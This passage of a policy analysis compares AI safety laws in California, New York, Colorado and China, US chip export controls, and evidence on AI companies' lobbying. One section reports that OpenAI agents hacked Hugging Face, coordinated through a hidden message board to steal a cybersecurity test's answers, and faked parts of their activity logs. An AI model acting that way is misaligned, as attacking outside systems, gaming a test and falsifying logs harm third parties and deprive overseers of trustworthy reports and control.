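| Publication | Safety protocol | Framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty | No duty |
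| Liability | Attorney general can seek penalties after harm or an imminent threat | Attorney general can sue over broken disclosure duties or a broken framework | Attorney general can sue over similar breaches |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dropped along the way | New agency; most penalties before any harm | Outside audits from 2030; $10 million penalties; public reports on risks from internal use | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; penalties of $10 million and $30 million |
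| Who wanted it dropped | Anthropic | Industry opponents | Governor Hochul |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cuts to SB 53 and says lawmakers made them "to address opposition concerns". By then the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further amendments. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, also attributes the weaker text to industry lobbying.

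This is close to the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for, since it includes changes between drafts and an official account of whom they were for. But it isn't protective capture, because lawmakers also spared newcomers by raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. The lower penalty helps the largest companies, because $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion.

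Whether the public lost from these changes depends on what the missing provisions would have done, and an incident in 2026 gives some idea.

### A hack that OpenAI didn't have to report

OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they faked parts of their activity logs.

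The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. One of its officials told a hearing in August that the hack, which is not known to have hurt anyone, "did not meet the threshold". The law requires a report if someone is killed or injured because a developer lost control of a model or its weights (the numbers that make up the model), or if a catastrophic risk materializes.

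Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless it does so in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This requirement seems closer to what happened, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the state evidently didn't think it did.

One change made for SB 53's opponents limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The committee didn't specify which categories, so the earlier text might not have covered the hack either. SB 1047 probably would have, because it defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm followed. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his original bill would have applied. He was running for Congress at the time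 and had an incentive to say so, but the bill's text supports his claim.

The outside investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Auditors under SB 1047 would have had a legal duty to check the company's compliance. The audits that lawmakers cut from SB 53 would have made no difference here, because they weren't due to start until 2030.

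Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws. Companies know most about the technology, so the state lets them design their own precautions and then checks what they claim. Gathering evidence is a sensible aim when nobody knows which precautions work, but the law produced no official report on the most informative incident of its first year. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

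Companies may not be following even these rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack.

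### Is 10^26 operations still the frontier?

SB 53 counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and error). Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer uses another 10% on reinforcement learning, the total reaches about 1.06 × 10^26, and the law covers the model.

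Even with this broad count, many leading models fall below the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. But Our World in Data estimates that OpenAI's largest model, GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the most of any model with an estimate.

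Anthropic probably can't avoid SB 53, because the law covers a developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the computing threshold. A commenter on backslashN's post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used enough computing to exceed it.

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to models above its compute threshold. A company's framework has to cover its "frontier models", and the company must publish a report only when it releases a new one. If a smaller Claude model escaped and someone died, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report the incident. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models is ten times lower, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would have to meet the EU's strictest rules for models but almost none in California.

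The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 addressed one way around a compute threshold, which is to train a very large model and use its outputs to teach a smaller, cheaper one. This method is called distillation. The bill treated the smaller model as a frontier model too if its computing cost more than $5 million.

California's threshold will be hard to change. SB 1047 would have let officials update its definition of a covered model starting in 2027. An early version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but lawmakers removed it in response to the bill's opponents. Now the state's technology department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

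Newsom's warning about smaller models has therefore proved partly right, though the law he signed has the same problem. A threshold based on capability might work better. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to set limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. This would capture gains from more efficient training methods, which a count of operations misses, but not abilities gained through reinforcement learning.

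### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, regulated AI by its use. It covered systems that helped make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, schooling or health care. Developers and the organizations using their software had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most organizations using the software also had to assess its effects every year, tell people they were using it, explain unfavorable decisions and offer an appeal to a human where possible.

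Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with open reservations and asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Business groups, technology companies and consumer advocates couldn't agree on the changes. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the law until June 30, 2026, and in May 2026 it replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new version keeps notices, explanations and human review, but drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments.

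Colorado's law, like the EU's high-risk rules, would have burdened many ordinary businesses and was similarly delayed. SB 53, which covers far fewer companies and requires much less of them, took effect on time. Because nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's first law, it can't have deprived anyone of a useful tool, but it also didn't help job applicants rejected by faulty software.

### Would a frontier regulator make things worse?

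Dean Ball objected to giving any agency power over models. He later co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, and has since joined OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines that California has created the Frontier Model Division, no catastrophe follows, and the staff file safety paperwork and worry about their budget.

Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who ask the division whether the models are biased or follow the state curriculum. The division has no authority over schooling, but it oversees the models. So it rereads the developer's paperwork, finds the safety assurances inadequate and encourages a lawsuit. Grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers. Ball thinks doctors or lawyers could use a model regulator in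 the same way.

California hasn't tested this, because SB 53 divides the work among existing offices, none of which can block a model. New York will come closer in 2027, when an office in its financial regulator begins to oversee frontier developers. But professions threatened by AI can get its use restricted without a frontier agency. Illinois's ban on AI therapy reserves that work for licensed professionals, and New York City restricted chatbots in schools through its ordinary authority over classrooms. Refusing to create a model regulator might therefore protect everyday uses less than Ball hopes.

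Two other critics argue that regulation could make advanced AI more dangerous. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tells four stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In one, a safety researcher has spent two months looking for dangerous abilities in a new model and wants to continue, but her manager orders her to work only on the model's trouble recognizing some faces, because an outdated rule requires a fix before release. In another, a regulator approves large training runs for defense contractors but refuses computing power to a small group doing harmless safety research. The other two describe an American ban that drives research to less careful countries, and a licensing law that shuts down open-source models and doubles the profits of the largest companies.

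SB 53 doesn't ban anything, license anyone or ration computing power, so none of these stories fits it. They are better arguments against stronger laws, and the licensing story is a clear case of protective capture. SB 53 avoids these dangers mainly because it restrains developers so little.

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, doubts governments' motives. Politicians gain from helping organized groups before the next election and from beating rival countries, he argues, while most victims of a global catastrophe would live abroad or in the future. He expects governments to restrict civilian AI and race to build military AI, as he thinks they did with nuclear technology. (American reactor orders and warhead numbers don't fit that pattern very well.)

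Tabarrok also thinks politicians will redirect advocacy even when it succeeds. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have meant its effect on jobs.

One commenter replied that companies have even shorter horizons than governments. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer still looks after the soil because exhausted land sells for less. This reasoning applies to damage that lowers the farm's value, but an AI company's shareholders can't lose more than their investment, however much a disaster harms everyone else. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but wants a reason to believe that governments would improve them.

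Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it fails but think the alternative is worse. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, wasn't persuaded and argued that people who think disaster is almost certain should be especially careful not to make things worse, since their best hope is that they are mistaken.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would help. Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worth it for people alive today. Kokotajlo thought a well-timed one-year pause would improve the odds by at least 10 percentage points. Barnett, who put the total risk not much above 10%, found it hard to see how any measure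 could reduce it that much.

Kokotajlo favored some kinds of regulation but worried that rules based on testing would exempt the big companies that most needed to slow down. At a minimum, he wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe. SB 53 requires something similar, but the largest developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state confidentially. An earlier draft would have made those assessments public.

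A reader of Ball's essay gave a more political reason to accept a modest law. If a scandal broke while there was no regulator, politicians would panic and write new rules that would probably be broader and worse. Events since the Hugging Face hack partly support this. Newsom's office set out steps toward mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several stronger bills that California legislators introduced on December 7. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

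SB 27 would directly restrict the inputs to frontier development, which neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 did. Mowshowitz endorses it, but says he wouldn't have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. SB 53 was already in force when the scandal broke and didn't prevent calls for much tougher rules. But SB 27 targets the companies building the most capable models, so it isn't the broad reaction against everyday AI that Ball's reader feared.

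## China: content rules at home and chip controls from abroad

California's SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Chinese developers already face a similar limit from abroad, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since August 2023, they have also had to follow their own government's rules on what chatbots may tell the public. Those are mainly use rules, so use rules and a limit on an input can be compared in the same country.

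### What a company must do before it launches a chatbot

China's rules cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public on the mainland. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in AGORA's translation, prohibit several kinds of output, including content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. Services must also "uphold the Core Socialist Values". A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

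A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*, because the company files its algorithm with the national regulator and the service through a provincial office.

China's information security standards committee set out the tests in February 2024. A company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted questions include some on China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing every question related to politics.

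The measures don't apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A company can therefore train a model of any size, test it and use it for its own research before filing anything. The measures require services offered to the public to use data from lawful sources, but they don't limit computing power or require permission to train a model.

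### How the draft became easier to obey

The regulator published a much stricter draft in April 2023. It would have banned companies from profiling users, made them check users' real names, and given them three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The July version dropped all three, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), though other laws may still require identity checks. The draft had also required output to be "true and accurate". According to Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, the final text requires only effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable.

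MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, ranks the measures among the most heavily amended in the regulator's history and considers the exemption for research and non-public uses the most important change. For example, the rules don't cover a hospital's diagnostic model if the public can't use it.

The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, thinks comments from firms such as Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi, and from government-linked research institutes, influenced the revisions. That meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard, but it is weak evidence of capture that harmed the public, because no developer could have guaranteed that a language model's output was always true. The government also had its own reasons to relent. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) attributes the softer text to the need to compete for global leadership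 in AI, which the American chip controls had already made harder.

### What the filings cost users and small firms

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) ("Announcement on generative AI services that have completed filing"). Another 955 apps had registered with a local office, a simpler process open to apps that run on someone else's filed model. The pace is increasing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 filed services at the end of 2025, so companies filed 497 in the next ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

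The wait is probably the larger expense for a small firm. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing, which has more filed models than any other city, reached the two-month average by giving companies individual guidance. A start-up that spends $100,000 a month on salaries and has nothing else to sell would still spend $200,000 during that wait, before it had its first customer. A large company waits just as long but can pay its staff with revenue from other products.

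The local route reduces this burden but makes small firms depend on companies that already have a filed model. Fine-tuning is also common. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* counted 201 models in the city, including 109 adapted versions of models already on the register. Established developers gain some customers this way, though many small firms would build on a larger company's model anyway because training their own is expensive.

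Even so, the market has grown quickly. *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (Cao, 2026) reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 141.7% in a year. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new companies in six months. These figures don't rule out a real loss, because they don't show what people would have used without the rules. As with apps under the GDPR, some of the loss may be products that nobody launched, which wouldn't appear in a register of approved services.

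The rules also limit the answers users can get. A chatbot filed with the regulator can help a student with calculus but can't give a frank account of the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Some products reach Chinese users late. Apple extended the filing for its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops only in November 2026, two years after Americans got the features, according to a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) ("Regulator: 133 generative AI services completed filing in September and October"). Filing may not be the main reason for the delay, since Apple also had commercial and political problems to solve in China.

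The government wants control over what people read and enforces its content rules, so they aren't symbolic regulation. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) ("AI Monthly"). Some of those products may have been fraudulent or harmful by any country's standards. But the censorship burdens anyone who wants an honest answer about politics, even when the rule works exactly as intended.

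The measures do not appear to have slowed frontier development much. In January 2025, about 17 months after they took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. Developers must have spent some time filtering data and preparing tests, but the exemption let them continue training meanwhile.

### What the United States restricts

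The American controls began in October 2022 with the most powerful data center chips and the equipment to make them. Since October 2023 a data center chip has generally needed an export licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips with high performance for their area need one too. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

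The original rule restricted chips based partly on how fast they could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold the result to China as the H800, which did calculations as fast as the restricted version. The 2023 revision closed this loophole and required officials to presume that they should refuse sales to China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that the revision also required a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

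A company can keep using the chips it already owns after a ban on new sales. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the United States banned sales of the H800 to China. Stockpiled chips lose value as newer ones come out, but they gave Chinese developers time to adapt.

Smuggling has probably mattered more. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China (summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1 million chips. The estimate doesn't give the net effect of the controls, which depends on how much computing power China would have had without them. But it does show that enforcement was poor enough for smugglers to supply several very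 large data centers.

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, because the controls covered the physical sale of the chips but not their remote use. A data center in Malaysia or Singapore could buy the chips and rent them out over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, had sold remote access to Chinese companies.

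### The rule on rented chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. The new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule applies worldwide and covers data centers that start serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Centers that already had such customers must get a licence by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

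Computing power counts as significant above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, so 760 H800s could have trained it in about five months. But a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, would take 760 H200s more than ten years at 40% of their top 16-bit speed. The threshold therefore leaves room for small projects and for models like those of 2024, but not for the largest training runs of 2026. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a Chinese company can't easily avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten linked buildings.

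Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents most of the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that it usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). This forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes the worst case, and each release after a longer wait might be a bigger step. Still, no other rule examined so far has led a developer to expect such a long delay in its most advanced work.

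Chips aren't the only reason for delays. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told Reuters, in the report The Business Times carried, that the model was late partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation (training on their models' answers). That part of the delay came from private companies protecting their products, not from regulation. The new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters, which it says performs as well as ones with 2 to 3 trillion, so scarcity may also be leading Chinese developers to get more performance from smaller models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap with competitors at up to nine months.

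Ordinary users bear some of the burden. The threshold is based on computing power, regardless of how the customer uses it, and a Chinese company needs chips to answer its customers' questions as well as to train models. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and use foreign data centers to run finished models. It has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the rule delayed or cancelled.

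### Did Nvidia capture the chip rules?

Nvidia stood to gain from weaker controls. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million through the Semiconductor Industry Association and spoke with government officials several times a day. If a chip sells for $30,000, the campaign cost about as much as 350 chips. No group of citizens has a comparable stake in keeping chips away from China, which is the imbalance Stigler described.

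The table lists the main changes since President Trump returned to office, with the reasons that officials gave or that could explain each change without Nvidia's influence. It draws on Morrison Foerster's account, Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the Federal Register (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reasons other than lobbying |
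|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration | Looser | Allied governments had objected too |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends for a year a rule extending export bans to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser | China suspended its controls on rare earths |
| January 2026 | BIS sets conditions for selling chips such as the H200 to China | Looser | Officials wanted China to depend on American chips |
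| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms abroad still need licences | Restates the 2023 rule | Companies were unsure what still applied |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and adds licence requirements for five countries | Stricter | Officials wanted to stop companies evading the existing controls |

Nvidia came closest to getting what it wanted in the H200 decision. The company had lobbied hard to sell the chips to China, and Trump agreed in exchange for a 25% payment to the government. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would help national security by keeping China dependent on American technology and discouraging it from developing its own.

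Selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was more certain to give Chinese developers computing power than to stop China from building an alternative. The sales could slow Huawei, whose chips would improve faster with more customers, because a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei. But the Chinese government wanted its own chips long before the H200 decision, and its 2023 measures on chatbots also encourage "independent innovation" in chips.

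The January rule still restricts Nvidia. It caps sales of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers, so if Americans have received a million H200s, China can get 500,000. A laboratory independent of the seller has to test each shipment, and the buyer has to screen for unauthorized remote users.

Caputo and Curi's account of enforcement is stronger evidence of capture that weakens the controls. In May, in August and on November 5, 2026, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting chips to China. According to their sources, Lutnick and an undersecretary resisted each time, even after officials had seen a classified memo about a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. If so, the department responsible for the controls was delaying a policy the president had already chosen.

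The account comes from six unnamed people, at least some of whom were on the other side of an argument within the administration. The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the rest. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war, a concern an official could have without Nvidia's influence. The rare earths deal shows that China was able to retaliate. The case for capture is stronger here than for most AI rules, but lobbying and fear of retaliation were both reasons to oppose the controls, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

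The influence had limits. The White House announced in 2025 that it would undo the Biden administration's chip controls, but officials later began work on a new restriction, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) reports that in September Nvidia and its rival AMD were still lobbying to weaken chip provisions in the annual defense bill. Then the suspicions about Megaspeed became a public scandal. Huang resigned on November 12, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), and the government released the rule within days.

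BIS (2026) wrote in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual because BIS normally handles export controls itself. As with the airlines in 1978, publicity and determined officials defeated a rich industry that had been winning. Nvidia can still try to change the rule, because companies can comment on it until January 19, 2027.

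American cloud companies may have gained from the November rule. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many sales to companies with headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian data center operator now needs licences that an American competitor in Malaysia can avoid. The official reason for the rule is that chips sent to those countries might end up in China. There is no public evidence that American cloud companies asked for the advantage.

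### A limit on one country's developers

As one would expect, China's content rules burden users but barely affect training, while foreign chip controls reduce the supply of chips and can delay new models. China's government wanted to catch up, so it had little reason to add its own limit on development.

The chip controls count against the idea that governments can't or won't restrict frontier development. But Washington adopted them to stay ahead of China in military and economic power, not to reduce the risks of advanced AI in general. Nuclear non-proliferation, by contrast, at least committed the leading powers to seek disarmament. The chip controls fit Tabarrok's view that politicians care about beating rival countries. The January rule also requires exporters to show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers.

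A chip that Moonshot can't rent may also go to someone else. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and late November. That makes computing power cheaper for developers outside China, some of whom are closer to the frontier than Moonshot is. The controls can therefore slow Chinese development without slowing the world's most advanced work, and might speed that work up a little. No American rule yet limits how many chips a domestic developer can use, though several company leaders have called for a slower pace.

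## What is known about AI companies' influence on US policy

No American rule limits a domestic developer's computing power, possibly because AI companies have prevented it. The companies spend more every year trying to influence policy. What they have achieved is much harder to determine, and they have lost some of their biggest policy fights.

### What experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and universities, along with one current and one former congressional staffer. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the six most common answers.

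| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would let China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research that depends on company computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was built |
| Status | 7 | Presenting company engineers as the people who really understand AI |
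| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. The former staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone in Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, describes something similar at the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where most participants came from the technology industry and speakers dismissed some kinds of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American.

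Most of the experts feared capture that would weaken regulation, including by leaving no rules at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to newcomers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already keeps small firms out.

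Three experts said companies had pushed for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on general-purpose models. If that lobbying succeeded, hospitals, schools and employers would have to do the paperwork while developers carried on as before. Companies that would normally oppose a rule on everyday uses may accept it if their customers bear most of the cost. This is one way both of Mowshowitz's worries could come true at once.

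Most of the experts Wei and colleagues consulted didn't think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. No US rules on general-purpose AI were in force in early 2024, so there was little to capture. The experts were chosen partly through personal referrals, and nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models was approached. The study counted how many experts mentioned each channel of influence, but didn't measure how much policy changed as a result.

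### What 100 news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles about AI regulation for 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from bribery and lobbying to complaining in public about unfair rules. Seven experts had drawn up the list over ten months of weekly meetings, based on their discussions and earlier research. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits.

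The articles contained 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common argument against regulation, which appeared in 16 articles, was that it stifles innovation.

These numbers depend heavily on who chose the articles and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article separately. At first, their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They agreed on a final list through discussion, but another team might have agreed on a different one.

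The definition is also much looser than Carpenter and Moss's. Under it, an official who repeats an industry argument counts as captured, even if the official believed the argument long before meeting any lobbyist.

The main problem is that news articles can show that a company tried to influence policy without showing whether it succeeded, and more articles or more careful readers wouldn't solve this. Suppose Reuters reports that OpenAI's lobbyists met a senator on Monday and that she voted against a safety bill on Thursday. The article is good evidence that they tried to influence her. But if she had already opposed the bill for a year, the lobbyists changed nothing, and the article would be much the same. The most effective lobbying may not appear in the news at all, since reporters have nothing to write about when a senator quietly decides not to introduce a bill. Birhane and colleagues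 accept that their results can't establish any effect on regulation. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a researcher likewise says that the team can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

### Who gives evidence to regulators

Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned that companies can use this process for "information capture" by submitting so much technical material that nobody else has the resources to check it.

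Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using 2,664 comments about AI that 10 agencies received in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information. They excluded mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

In their comments, businesses cited less evidence than most other organizations. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly 10. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more than three times as many legal sources, so businesses may leave the legal argument to them.

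Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often. About half of the business comments did so at least once, a share no higher than for other groups. Just 38 organizations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, produced 55% of all self-citations.

This is evidence against information capture through public comments. It is weaker evidence against information capture in general, because a company can describe unpublished test results without citing anything, or explain them to officials in a private meeting. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rules, since many of the 40 proceedings haven't led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time.

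### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government, and the figures below come mostly from counts of those filings. Particle's *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* give annual totals. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of the industry, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* give figures for 2026.

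| Company | All of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $7.1 million | $6.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1 million | $4.1 million | $3.6 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Under $3.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |

The 2025 figure for Anthropic's lobbying spending is an upper limit. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that it spent $210,000 in 2023, when it began lobbying.

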